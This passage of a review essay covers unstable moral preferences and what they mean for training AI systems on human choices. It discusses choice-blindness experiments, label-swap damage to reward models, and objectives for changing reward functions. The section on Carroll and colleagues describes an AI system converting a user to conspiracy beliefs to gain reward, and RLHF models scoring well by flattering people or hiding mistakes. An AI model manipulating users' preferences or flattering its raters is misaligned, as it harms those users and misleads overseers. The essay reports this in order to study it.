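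Morris and colleagues found that participants described their own weights more accurately than another person who saw all their choices and was paid for accurate guesses. This suggests that participants had some inside knowledge, and weren't only inferring their weights from remembered choices as an outsider could. They were less accurate at reporting whether they had used a shortcut, such as looking at only one attribute.

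These results are compatible with the stockings experiment. People who picked the rightmost stockings were responding to something they had not been thinking about, whereas people choosing homes were deliberately comparing the attributes they later reported. The woman may well be able to report that dependents matter more to her than life-years. But she can hardly report that she missed the line about dependents, because she doesn't know she did. If researchers ask why she switched, she will probably look for an explanation among the features she did see. The risk of a wrong explanation is greatest when inattention or chance caused the switch, because researchers might then record a moral reason that played no part in it.

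Morris and colleagues also asked about average weights immediately after a long run of similar choices. Their results support trusting people's reports about what generally matters to them in such choices. The researchers did not test moral choices or ask anyone to explain why one answer had changed.

### Moral judgments without a defence

In 2000, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy studied moral judgments that people could not defend. In their best-known story, an adult brother and sister have sex once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Many participants called this wrong and gave reasons that the story ruled out, such as the risk of a disabled child. When an interviewer pointed this out, they often admitted they could not explain their judgment but kept it. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding. Haidt later argued that moral judgments come mainly from quick intuitions,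 and that people mostly reason afterwards to justify them.

Critics think these participants probably had reasons. Royzman, Kim and Leeman reported in 2015 that many people did not believe the siblings' behaviour was harmless. Someone who thinks it could damage a family has a reason to condemn it, even if the interviewer insists that no damage occurred. Others may object to incest on principle, whatever its consequences. Dumbfounding is good evidence that people can keep a judgment after their arguments for it have failed, but not that they never had a reason. Similarly, the woman's switch to B may not have been random, even if she cannot explain it.

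### Explaining an answer one never gave

Researchers can test stated reasons more directly by secretly changing a person's answer and asking them to explain it. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a change "choice blindness". In the original experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87 percent of the swaps went unnoticed at the time, and 70 percent remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice with details that appeared only in the face they had rejected.

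*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) did the same with moral opinions. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether it can be permissible to harm the innocent. The rest rated current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. Some statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants turned that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed versions with the opposite meaning underneath. Someone who had agreed with forbidding governments to monitor email now appeared to have agreed with permitting it.

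The researchers then asked participants to read out three of their answers and explain them. The researchers had reversed two of the three. Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, usually by saying they must have misread the question. Still, 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

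Indifference is a poor explanation for the missed reversals. These reversals had moved people's answers by 4.4 points on average, and even when the original answer was at one end of the scale, participants missed 31 percent of the reversals. People who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice, but politically active participants noticed more often when the topic was a current controversy.

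The experimenter also restated each opinion with a question such as "so you do agree that...?", which made the meaning clear but may have made it awkward to object. Hall and colleagues tried to reduce this awkwardness by assuring participants that nobody would judge their opinions, and later gave them several chances to say that something had seemed wrong. A person might also see good arguments on both sides of a question such as surveillance, and sincerely offer the ones that fit the answer on the page. Accepting a reversal therefore doesn't prove that someone had no view. But the experiment does establish that a fluent moral argument is poor evidence of what the speaker thought a few minutes earlier.

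### Swapped choices between chatbot replies

Wu, who also studied how wrong labels affect reward models, tried the technique on the kind of choices that developers use to train language models. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of replies from a public dataset. A swap worked as follows:

1. The participant read a conversation and two possible replies side by side, and selected the better one.
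2. After a pause of 0.8 seconds, a new page showed only one reply, under a heading that said the participant had selected it.
3. On four of the 20 trials, this was the reply the participant had rejected. The page gave no letter or other label that might reveal the change.
4. The participant wrote a justification. Participants also justified six ordinary choices, so the request did not give the swaps away.

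Participants explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent. Wu sorted all 200 responses by comparing what people wrote with the two replies.

| What the participant wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the reply they had selected | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the reply they had originally selected | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the rejected reply now on the page | 42 | 21% |
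| Something too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 cases in the third row are the clearest examples of confabulation. One participant had selected a reply that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised that reply for its accurate information.

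But among the undetected swaps, reasons that fitted the original choice were more common, with 69 cases. If we leave out vague answers and objections, 62 percent of the justifications described the reply the participant had originally chosen. Wu takes the 69 cases as signs of an implicit memory of that choice. A simpler possibility is that participants remembered why they had chosen and wrote it down without reading the page closely. Their reasons could then be accurate, and they would have missed only the change on the screen.

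The 9 percent figure also understates how many people suspected something. Eleven participants objected to at least one swap, and nine others described the manipulation only afterwards, in a questionnaire. Wu observes that silent suspicion makes no difference to a developer who collects only the labels. It does matter to the question of whether people know their own minds.

Many of the choices may have been close calls. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They also had no personal stake in the replies, which they had never seen before. Language models sorted the justifications, people checked some of them by hand, and Wu would like people to check more. The experiment therefore supports a practical warning that a written justification may not belong to the choice recorded beside it. It is much weaker evidence of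 how often people invent reasons for moral views they care about.

Accepting a swap can also change what people choose next. Wu did not test this, but cites experiments in which people who accepted a swapped face went on to prefer it in later choices, and others in which reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people like the substituted option more within seconds. These people had been misled about what they had chosen, which does not normally happen when a researcher asks for reasons. Still, someone who invents an explanation for a random answer may go on to choose in line with it, so asking people why they switched could itself change their preferences.

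### Criteria written down afterwards

An accurate account of someone's standards may not stay accurate after the day they give it. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. About three months later, the researchers asked for some of the scores again. Of these, 37.5 percent were unchanged, 37.5 percent had risen by one point and 25 percent had fallen by one point.

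Lin and colleagues do not say how many scores they collected the second time. The percentages are exactly three, three and two eighths, so there may have been only eight scores. With eight, 37.5 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 14 to 69 percent. No score moved by more than a point, which could happen if experts wavered between neighbouring scores. The comparison shows that experts sometimes give a different score later, but not how often they do so or whether they had reconsidered.

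The experts also described their criteria in a questionnaire, but only after the original scoring. An expert who had since become stricter about market size might correctly describe their new standard, but not the one behind their old scores. Lin and colleagues also suggest that the experts may have been justifying their scores in hindsight.

They found some indirect support for these concerns when they tried to make a language model imitate each expert. They used model editing, which changes selected parts of a trained model to insert information. Adding an expert's stated criteria to basic facts about the expert's background made predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. The criteria may have been wrong or out of date, or the experts may have relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words. But the editing method may also be bad at using written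 criteria. The researchers tried only one method on one fairly small model, so the result is weak evidence that the experts misunderstood themselves. Business proposals also differ from moral cases, although the problem of timing applies to both.

### Reasons as causes and as commitments

All these doubts are about whether a stated reason caused an earlier choice. But a reason can also be a commitment. When the woman says that B has already been punished, she may be wrong about why she chose as she did on Thursday and still be telling researchers how she thinks convictions should count from now on. Researchers can check that claim against new cases.

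Suppose the researchers show her five new pairs of patients who are alike except that one has five convictions but would gain twenty more years of life. With the weights from the original example, she picks the convicted patient 14 percent of the time if she still counts convictions as she did on Monday, and 77 percent of the time if she has stopped counting them. Her chance of picking the convicted patient in at least three of the five pairs is therefore about 2 percent if she still counts convictions and 92 percent if she doesn't. Five answers are enough here because the researchers could use her stated reason to choose the pairs.

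Her reason also supports predictions that a fitted weight does not. She might ignore convictions because the courts have already punished the crimes, or because she thinks a hospital should not judge character. Both reasons give convictions a weight of zero, but they have different implications for a patient who has admitted to a serious crime and never faced trial. That crime should count against the patient under the first reason but not under the second. The kidney study listed only crimes that had led to a conviction, so no answer in it could distinguish the two reasons.

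If a participant's new choices don't fit the reason she gave, she may never have held it, or she may have stated it too broadly. Researchers could show her the conflict and ask whether she would give up the reason or the choices.

If they do fit, researchers have evidence that she is committed to the reason, but not that it caused the switch. She might have picked B on Thursday almost at random, explained the choice by saying that B had already been punished, and found her explanation convincing. From then on she would choose accordingly and defend her view sincerely. That could be a genuine moral revision, but it would have happened after she changed her answer, when she was asked to explain it.

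A commitment can also rest on a mistake. In the swap experiments, people may defend a view partly because they mistakenly believe they chose it. To find out whether they still hold the view, researchers would have to tell them about the swap and ask again.

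## What trained models do with changed preferences, and which changes they should follow

Developers who have only a person's choices still have to train on them, including the ones that changed. Standard training treats every answer as equally good evidence of one fixed preference. When that assumption fails, the model predicts less accurately, and someone has to decide which of the person's preferences it should have learned.

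### Predicting people who change their answers

Keswani and colleagues measured the effect on prediction in their 2025 kidney study. They trained three kinds of model:

- A **Bradley-Terry network** computes each patient's score with a small neural network, so the score need not be a simple weighted sum.
- A **neural classifier** predicts the answer directly, without giving either patient a score.
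- **GPT-2**, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, reads the differences between the two patients as text. The researchers fine-tuned it to predict the answer.

For the first two, the researchers trained a separate model for each participant on 80 percent of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. For GPT-2, they pooled half of everyone's answers for training and tested on the other half.

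They then compared the four groups of participants, sorted by the stability of their answers and of their session models. The Bradley-Terry network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Both kinds of network had an error rate 11 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for the two groups that were stable on only one.

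With GPT-2, the difference between the most and least stable groups was only 0.05, but GPT-2 made more errors than the networks in all four groups, including the least stable. Its input described only the patients, so it gave the same prediction for everyone who saw the same pair. It was therefore often wrong about stable people too, whenever they disagreed with the majority.

Some of the difference between the groups follows from how the researchers formed them. A fitted model predicts the same answer every time it is given the same pair. If someone chooses A six times and B four times, the model will be wrong at least four of those ten times, whatever the reason for the split.

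### Unpredictable answers and outdated models

A model can be wrong because the person has changed since training, or because the person's answers are hard to predict at any time. With her original weights, the woman picks patient A over B 60 percent of the time, so a model with exactly those weights will predict A and be wrong 40 percent of the time, which is the best any model could do. If she stops counting convictions, she picks A only 31 percent of the time. The old model still predicts A and is now wrong 69 percent of the time, while an updated model would predict B and be wrong 31 percent of the time. Only 38 percentage points of the old model's error therefore come from its being outdated.

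To test whether models become less accurate as preferences drift, Keswani and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry networks on a single session and tested them on all later sessions. If so, errors should become more common as the person answers more questions after training. For the least stable group, errors did become more common when the researchers trained on session 1, 3 or 4. Errors also rose after training on session 2, but the rise was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

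A regression in the appendix helps separate the two sources of error. It estimates a starting error rate for each group and how much the error rate rises with the logarithm of the number of questions since training. The table shows the error rates these estimates imply at the first and sixtieth questions after training, assuming natural logarithms.

| Training session | Most stable group, question 1 | Most stable group, question 60 | Least stable group, question 1 | Least stable group, question 60 |
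|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9% | 16.4% | 24.3% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 15.1% | 26.5% | 27.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14.5% | 23.5% | 28.0% |
| 4 | 13.6% | 14.4% | 19.5% | 28.9% |

By question 60 the two groups differ by 13 to 15 percentage points in every row. In the first three rows, at least four fifths of that difference is already there at question 1, which suggests that the people in the group with more errors were harder to predict to begin with. But question 1 comes about two days after training, and any change in their preferences during those two days would also raise the starting error rate. Testing each model on some held-back answers from its own training session would separate these two explanations.

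The last row has the steepest rise, from 19.5 to 28.9 percent. Only one session was left for testing after session 4, so the whole increase happened in one sitting of about 22 minutes. Tiredness or falling attention explains the increase at least as well as a change in moral views does.

After training on session 2 or 3, however, the neural classifier's error rose faster for the most stable group than for the least stable. The regressions also treat repeated measurements of the same person as independent, which makes the trends look more certain than they are. There is good evidence that models predict unstable people poorly, but much weaker evidence that those people's changing preferences are the main reason.

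### Swapped labels in reward models

Wu instead deliberately damaged training data, using 160,800 pairs of chatbot replies from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the pairs, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with about two billion.

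Wu measured pairwise accuracy, which is the share of test pairs in which the chosen reply gets the higher score, and the reward margin, which is how much higher that score is on average. Wu estimates that DeBERTa's margin halved when 16 percent of labels were swapped, and Gemma's when 33 percent were. Accuracy fell much more slowly. DeBERTa's dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20 percent and 4.5 points with 30 percent.

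The Bradley-Terry formula helps to explain why. If people prefer reply A with probability P and a random share s of the labels are swapped, the recorded probability is

P′ = s + (1 − 2s) × P

Suppose P is 90 percent, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2. With a fifth of the labels swapped, P′ is 74 percent and the difference falls to 1.05. But A would still have the higher score until half the labels were swapped, so accuracy would not fall before that point if data were unlimited. With limited data it falls gradually, because smaller differences are harder to estimate.

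Accuracy alone can therefore fail to show a large loss of signal. In RLHF, a smaller margin also weakens the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which is weighted by β. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. If all scores shrank by the same factor, a developer could compensate by lowering β, but that would not correct pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. With 10 percent of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11 percent of the test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. With 30 percent swapped, it ranked 20 percent differently.

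Swaps on close calls did the most damage. Wu reversed the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margins, which nearly destroyed the signal in both models and led DeBERTa to rank 40 percent of test pairs differently from the clean model. Reversing the 30 percent with the largest margins changed only 23 percent of its rankings. This is a concern because people also change their answers most often on close calls, but Wu's procedure is a worst case rather than a simulation of an undecided person. Someone who chooses at random on a close call still gives their usual answer half the time, which removes information, whereas Wu's procedure gave the model consistently wrong information.

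Wu also checked whether damaged reward models lead to worse replies. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 candidate replies, a damaged reward model picked the best, and a clean reward model judged the pick. The benefit of choosing among many replies shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and disappeared at 50 percent. But the damaged models' own scores kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

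These reward models are small. Wu notes that production reward models typically have 7 to 70 billion parameters or more, and that larger models may tolerate more swaps, or the damage may be harder to detect in them. Some labels were also wrong before the swaps. Most importantly, random swaps imitate slips and choice noise, not moral revision. If the woman stopped counting convictions, her answers would change mainly on pairs in which one patient had convictions, and they would all change in the same direction. A model could learn that pattern well, but it would be difficult to decide whether it should.

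### Remedies and the mechanisms they assume

Several training methods can deal with changed answers, but each is built for a particular mechanism of change.

**Giving recent answers more weight** is suitable when people's preferences have really changed. In 2024, Son, Bankes and colleagues proposed a version of DPO that discounts older comparisons. It multiplies an answer's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each period that has passed, so an answer from two periods ago counts γ² times as much as a current one. The model follows recent preferences more closely as a result, but recent mistaken answers also influence it more.

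**Noise-robust training** suits random errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume that a known share ε of the labels are swapped, and correct the penalty for each answer accordingly:

corrected penalty = ((1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded answer − ε × penalty for the opposite answer) / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the penalty that clean labels would have given. The method ignores the order of the answers, so a lasting change looks like a run of errors. Newer work relaxes some of its assumptions. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) let the chance of a swap differ between comparisons, which makes sense if people make more errors when the options are close. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025) correct for noise during reinforcement learning. Wu objects that researchers using such methods must still be able to identify the pattern of errors. Differences caused by wording or context are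 not random and may not fit any pattern the method allows for.

**Modelling a person who is still learning** suits constructed preferences. In a 2019 framework by Chan and colleagues, the system helps someone who finds out what they like only by trying the options. It treats early answers as experiments and aims at the preferences the person will eventually form. This works if people settle on a view, but the system could mistake a tired person's short cuts for a mature preference.

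In their 2024 simulations, Keswani and colleagues found that active learning handles some kinds of noise better than others. When the simulated person had fixed weights and a random error affected each answer, a Bayesian active learning method beat random questions, even if the errors were large. When the person's weights varied randomly from question to question, the method had no advantage in most tests. If researchers know that early preferences are unstable, Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or weighting each answer in inverse proportion to its age. But to do this, researchers must know the mechanism behind the changes, which they often cannot learn from choices alone.

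The remedy can determine what the model learns. Suppose the woman judges her pair once in each of five sessions, choosing A four times and then B. The table shows the chance that she prefers A, fitted only to these five answers.

| Treatment of the answers | Fitted chance of choosing A | Patient the model favours |
|---|---|---|
| All answers count equally | 80% | A |
| Noise correction, assuming 10% of labels are swapped | 88% | A |
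| Weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, newest first | 56% | A |
| Each session counts 30% as much as the next (γ = 0.3) | 30% | B |

Noise correction makes the model more confident in A than counting the answers would, because it treats the final B as a probable error. Steeply discounting her earlier answers makes the same B the best evidence of what she now thinks. B wins only if γ is below about 0.52, so a gentler discount would leave A ahead. The steep discount gives the better target if she chose B because she concluded that the courts had already punished the crimes, while noise correction gives the better target if she chose B because she skipped a line.

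Further answers could show whether the change lasted. If she chose B in each of the next four sessions, a model that treated the first B as a slip would predict badly, and its developer would have reason to switch methods. But she might keep choosing B because she had revised her view, because she had got used to skipping the line about dependents, or because a persuasive chatbot had changed her mind. A model could predict her choices accurately in all three cases, so its accuracy wouldn't show that it should follow the change.

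### A model of changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) set out this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent observes the state of the world and takes an action, which earns a reward and helps determine the next state. Usually one fixed function sets the reward.

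In their version, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state" θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges an action. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the person's earlier self may judge an action good and their later self may judge it bad. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best under every θ the person could reach. More data would not resolve the ambiguity, because the person's possible selves disagree about what the agent should do.

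Their main example is a man called Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob values being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer who values being shown them at +100. Over five steps, showing them every time scores −100 once and +100 four times, a total of 300, while doing nothing scores 0. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him, against his original wishes.

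Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead. The table applies them to Bob, who starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Converts him |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Converts him |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Does nothing |
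| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have become without the system | Does nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, but the system must not alter how his preferences develop | Does nothing |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, about the next step only | Does nothing |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version of Bob the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob, each of whom must fare at least as well as without the system | Does nothing |

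Doing nothing seems right for Bob, but the same numbers could describe a system that can encourage him to start exercising, which he dreads now but would come to love. Many people would want an assistant to encourage him, yet the cautious objectives still recommend doing nothing. The mathematics is identical in both cases, but a different outcome seems desirable. Carroll and colleagues take this as a sign that the correct objective sometimes can't be determined from the formal structure.

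Each objective has further weaknesses. Initial reward can lock people into the preferences they started with, so a Bob who had started as a believer would remain one. It can also push people towards lives they will hate. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and a system pushes him to become one. He dislikes the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because it still follows his initial preferences. Myopic reward ignores the future, so it can favour clickbait that pleases people now and damages their trust later. ParetoUD is the safest for every version of the person, but it often permits no action. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk harmful influence or are too cautious to be of much use.

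They relate some of these objectives to existing practice. A reward model that developers train once and never update resembles initial reward. Standard RLHF for language models resembles final reward, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it has already affected them. A system can then score well by flattering them or hiding its mistakes. These comparisons are inexact. The examples are deliberately tiny, but they show that each objective can fail, though not how often any of them fails in practice.

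### Telling acceptable change from manipulation

The obvious next step is to let a model follow good preference changes and ignore bad ones. The philosopher Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change, and Carroll and colleagues cite her work on how hard it is to specify which influences are legitimate. Several proposals offer ways to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

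Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, judge changes partly by what people want for their own preferences. A meta-preference is a preference about one's preferences. For instance, a person with racist instincts may wish not to have them. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences form. Someone might be glad to become more generous by reading and thinking, but object to reaching the same view through subliminal messages. Franklin and colleagues consider both kinds of preference necessary for judging a change, because a good result does not always justify how a person arrived at it. They add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

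In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that finding out what caused a change is not enough. If a recommender system caused someone to like mushrooms, the change might be welcome to a person who feels they are missing out on good food and unwelcome to somebody else. They suggest that a system should predict how a recommendation would affect a user's preferences and ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. They acknowledge that the system could get around this by influencing the user's meta-preferences and then obtaining consent for anything.

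The woman's switch from A to B shows what information these proposals require. Suppose she read an article about punishment on Wednesday and would have welcomed being persuaded by a good argument. By her own standards, the change is acceptable. If instead a chatbot steered her while claiming to be neutral, and she would have objected to that, the change is manipulation. Her answers could be the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers would need to know what happened on Wednesday, what kinds of influence she accepts, and when she accepted them. The timing matters because consent she gives only afterwards might be a product of the same influence.

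*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) distinguishes between preference changes that come from better information and genuine changes of value. In the first case, a system can aim at informed preferences, which are those the person would have if they knew the relevant facts. If the woman switched because of a finding that children cope better after losing a parent than she had thought, a system should follow her new choice if the finding is true but not if it is false. In the second case, no fact can settle which view is right. Choices alone don't show which kind of change occurred, so someone would have to record what she believed before and after, what she read, and whether it was accurate.

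*Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, focuses on the path a person's preferences take over time rather than on single changes. That path should remain coherent, rest on good information, and stay within limits that protect the person from manipulation. The person should endorse it on reflection, and it should leave them with more power to act when the future is uncertain. Outside influence is not always suspect under this framework, since moral education and public health campaigns also set out to shape what people want. The framework also divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values.

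One layer can change without another changing. For example, the woman could switch her choice of patient because she applied the same idea of fairness more carefully. A record of her choices contains only the surface layer. All five requirements also concern the whole path or how the person came to follow it, so two points, such as A on Monday and B on Thursday, cannot show whether the path meets them.

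None of these proposals includes a tested procedure for sorting real changes. They also leave open whose endorsement counts when the earlier and later selves disagree. On Monday, the woman might be appalled by the view she will hold on Thursday, yet be grateful on Thursday that she changed. Researchers who know the full history would understand how the disagreement arose but would still have to decide which self's judgment to follow.

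### Following present choices

A much simpler policy is to follow whatever people choose now. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to help her order fast food. An assistant that refuses follows her earlier request, but the present Alice is the one who is hungry and has to live with the refusal. People do not normally have to justify a change of mind before others respect it.

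Any alternative gives someone the power to decide which changes count. A developer who dislikes the woman's new view could easily classify it as fatigue or undue influence. The history needed to justify that is often missing, and people who supply it themselves may sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Requiring a good explanation would also favour articulate people, since someone may have reconsidered carefully and still be unable to say what changed their mind.

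These are strong reasons not to overrule people lightly, but they support following people's present preferences, which their latest answers may not reflect. The woman's single choice of B on Thursday is weak evidence that her preferences have changed, and asking her again would respect her autonomy better than immediately retraining the model.

The policy is also riskier when the system can influence people. If developers reward the system for satisfying whatever preferences users have at each moment, it can earn reward by changing those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, as with Bob. A developer who follows users' present choices therefore still needs to know whether the system influenced those choices.

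Finally, much of the case for deferring to Alice is that the dinner is hers, whereas a choice between kidney patients mainly affects the patients. Keswani and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that moral preferences concern harm to others and aim at impartiality. If the woman switched to B because she skipped a line, following her switch would not meaningfully protect her autonomy, and patient A would lose the kidney as a result.

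## Methods that collect reasons along with choices

A developer cannot tell from the woman's choice of A or B whether she reconsidered or skipped a line. Researchers have proposed several ways to collect more information, but almost all of them record what a person thinks at one moment, and only one involves asking the person again later.

### Reports of conflict and indifference

The smallest addition is an option for people who cannot decide. Flanigan and Si tested this with simulated people. Some versions let a person report conflict (strong reasons on both sides) separately from indifference (hardly any reason on either), while a simpler version had a single "undecided" answer for both. This only adds another possible value of R to the data. Either kind of report could substantially reduce the number of questions the learning algorithm needed.

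An undecided answer helps because it shows that the person is close to the point where their choice would switch. Suppose researchers know only that the woman's penalty for a serious crime lies between 0 and 1.2, and they show her two patients who would be tied if it were 0.6. If her answers contained no noise, the researchers could use a choice to rule out half the range. An answer of "undecided" might narrow the penalty to between 0.5 and 0.7, a sixth of the range. Narrowing it that far would take three forced choices.

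Each report describes a state, but reports on two days make a reversal easier to interpret. If the woman reports conflict on both Monday and Thursday, there is no switch to explain. If she picks A and then B when she could have said "undecided" both times, a mental coin toss is a less likely explanation, although she may still have missed a line. Real people might also choose "undecided" to avoid an unpleasant decision or save effort, so the savings could be smaller outside a simulation.

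Researchers can't learn from the button what she is undecided about, but they might with priority-aware learning, Flanigan and Si's proposal to ask for people's priorities first. People would state them in free text and in answers to structured questions. If the woman wrote that neither region should go without a kidney, the system could ask her to compare whole allocations and estimate how much weight she gives this priority relative to her others.

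Flanigan and Si expect the resulting model to be easier to inspect, because it consists of priorities the person named. They also expect it to learn faster when decisions are complex. But the method depends on people being able to list what matters to them, and four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their minds about a feature during the interview. Like a choice, a list of priorities records what a person thought at one time, so researchers would have to ask for it again to see whether it had changed.

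### Options beyond the two sides

People who dislike both options in a forced comparison cannot ask for a better one. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested what happens when people are given one. They assembled 307 dilemmas, about half adapted from film plots and half from situations that AI systems might face. Each dilemma had two original actions, and the researchers added a compromise that keeps something from each side and a reframed option that changes the problem itself, for instance by bringing in someone the dilemma had left out. Graduate students and graduates wrote these additions for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

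Although a kidney can't be divided, the woman might accept a compromise, such as a lottery with better odds for the patient who has waited longer. Reframing the choice might mean looking for a living donor among B's relatives.

Five people judged each dilemma, and the researchers took the majority answer. The compromise won in 36 percent of dilemmas, the reframed option in 25 percent, and one of the two original actions in the remaining 39 percent. Together, the two added options won 61 percent of the time, moderately more than the 50 percent expected from random clicking. But in a forced choice between the original actions, everyone who preferred an added option would have been recorded as supporting one of those actions.

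The researchers stored participants' choices but not their reasons. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sort the chosen options by which of 16 values they expressed. In the film dilemmas, adding the two options raised the share of human choices labelled "wisdom" by 5.8 percentage points and lowered the shares labelled "justice" by 3.7 and "truthfulness" by 3.5.

Choi and colleagues call these differences value shifts, but they can arise without anyone changing their values. If the woman chose A from two options on Monday and a lottery from four on Thursday, the label on her choice might change from accountability to fairness only because the lottery had not been available on Monday. The study compares totals under two formats rather than following individuals over time.

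Its results are also a reason for caution about using language models in place of people. Human participants chose the additions written by people (60 percent) about as often as those written by GPT-5 (62 percent). Fifteen language models chose the human-written additions 41 percent of the time and the GPT-5 additions 82 percent of the time. The two sets of additions belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap.

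### Moral Graph Elicitation

A much more ambitious method, Moral Graph Elicitation, collects the values behind people's answers and their judgments about which changes of value are improvements. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* on 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation.

Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks for advice, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The participant then told a chatbot interviewer running on OpenAI's GPT-4 what an AI system should consider when it replies.

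The chatbot interviewer had to get from participants' opinions to their values. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, needing one that is open is only practical, but wanting one where the two can talk intimately reflects something the person cares about. If a participant offered a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good it was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time when the participant had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it and what that person would pay attention to.

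The chatbot turned the answers into a values card with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to pay attention to. A card from the homework question, "Igniting Curiosity", lists signs of real interest and chances to guide someone towards their passions. Participants could ask for changes, and 97 percent of them arrived at a card. A program then merged cards that seemed to express the same value. In a later check, 95 percent of participants felt the merged card represented them well.

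The next step was about change. GPT-4 looked for pairs of cards in which one might be a wiser version of the other, and wrote a story in which an invented person moves between them. For the cards "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity", the story has three parts:

1. The person realises what both values were really about, which is a sense of achievement and personal growth.
2. They see that curiosity can drive growth better than discipline alone.
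3. They work out what becomes of their old habits of attention. For instance, they had looked for role models of discipline, and they now find role models among curious people too.

Participants read three such stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser, with "not sure" as a third answer. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the context in which it applied. The cards and arrows together make up the moral graph.

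Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, to rank the cards and find the values that should guide a model. Suppose ten people judge that moving from discipline to curiosity makes a person wiser, and six judge the same of moving from curiosity to a third value. Curiosity would win a simple vote count by ten to six, but PageRank ranks the third value higher because it passes curiosity's support on to that value.

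Participants took a median of 15 minutes to complete the process, which produced 85 values and 100 arrows. The arrows formed only one small loop, in which a value would count as wiser than itself. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, 70 percent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 89 percent thought their own value was placed fairly in the graph. An appendix describes the second 89 percent figure as the share who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, but a question about fair placement doesn't support such a strong claim.

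The ranking also seemed to reflect relevant experience. In 60 of the interviews about abortion, participants said they had had or considered one. The value these participants expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers ranked values by counting votes. This example is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one scenario.

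Participants selected cards as wise for their own scenario at nearly the same rate whether the cards came from that scenario (38.2 percent) or a different one (38.3 percent). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. It could also mean that many cards are agreeable enough to suit almost any situation.

### Whose change the graph records

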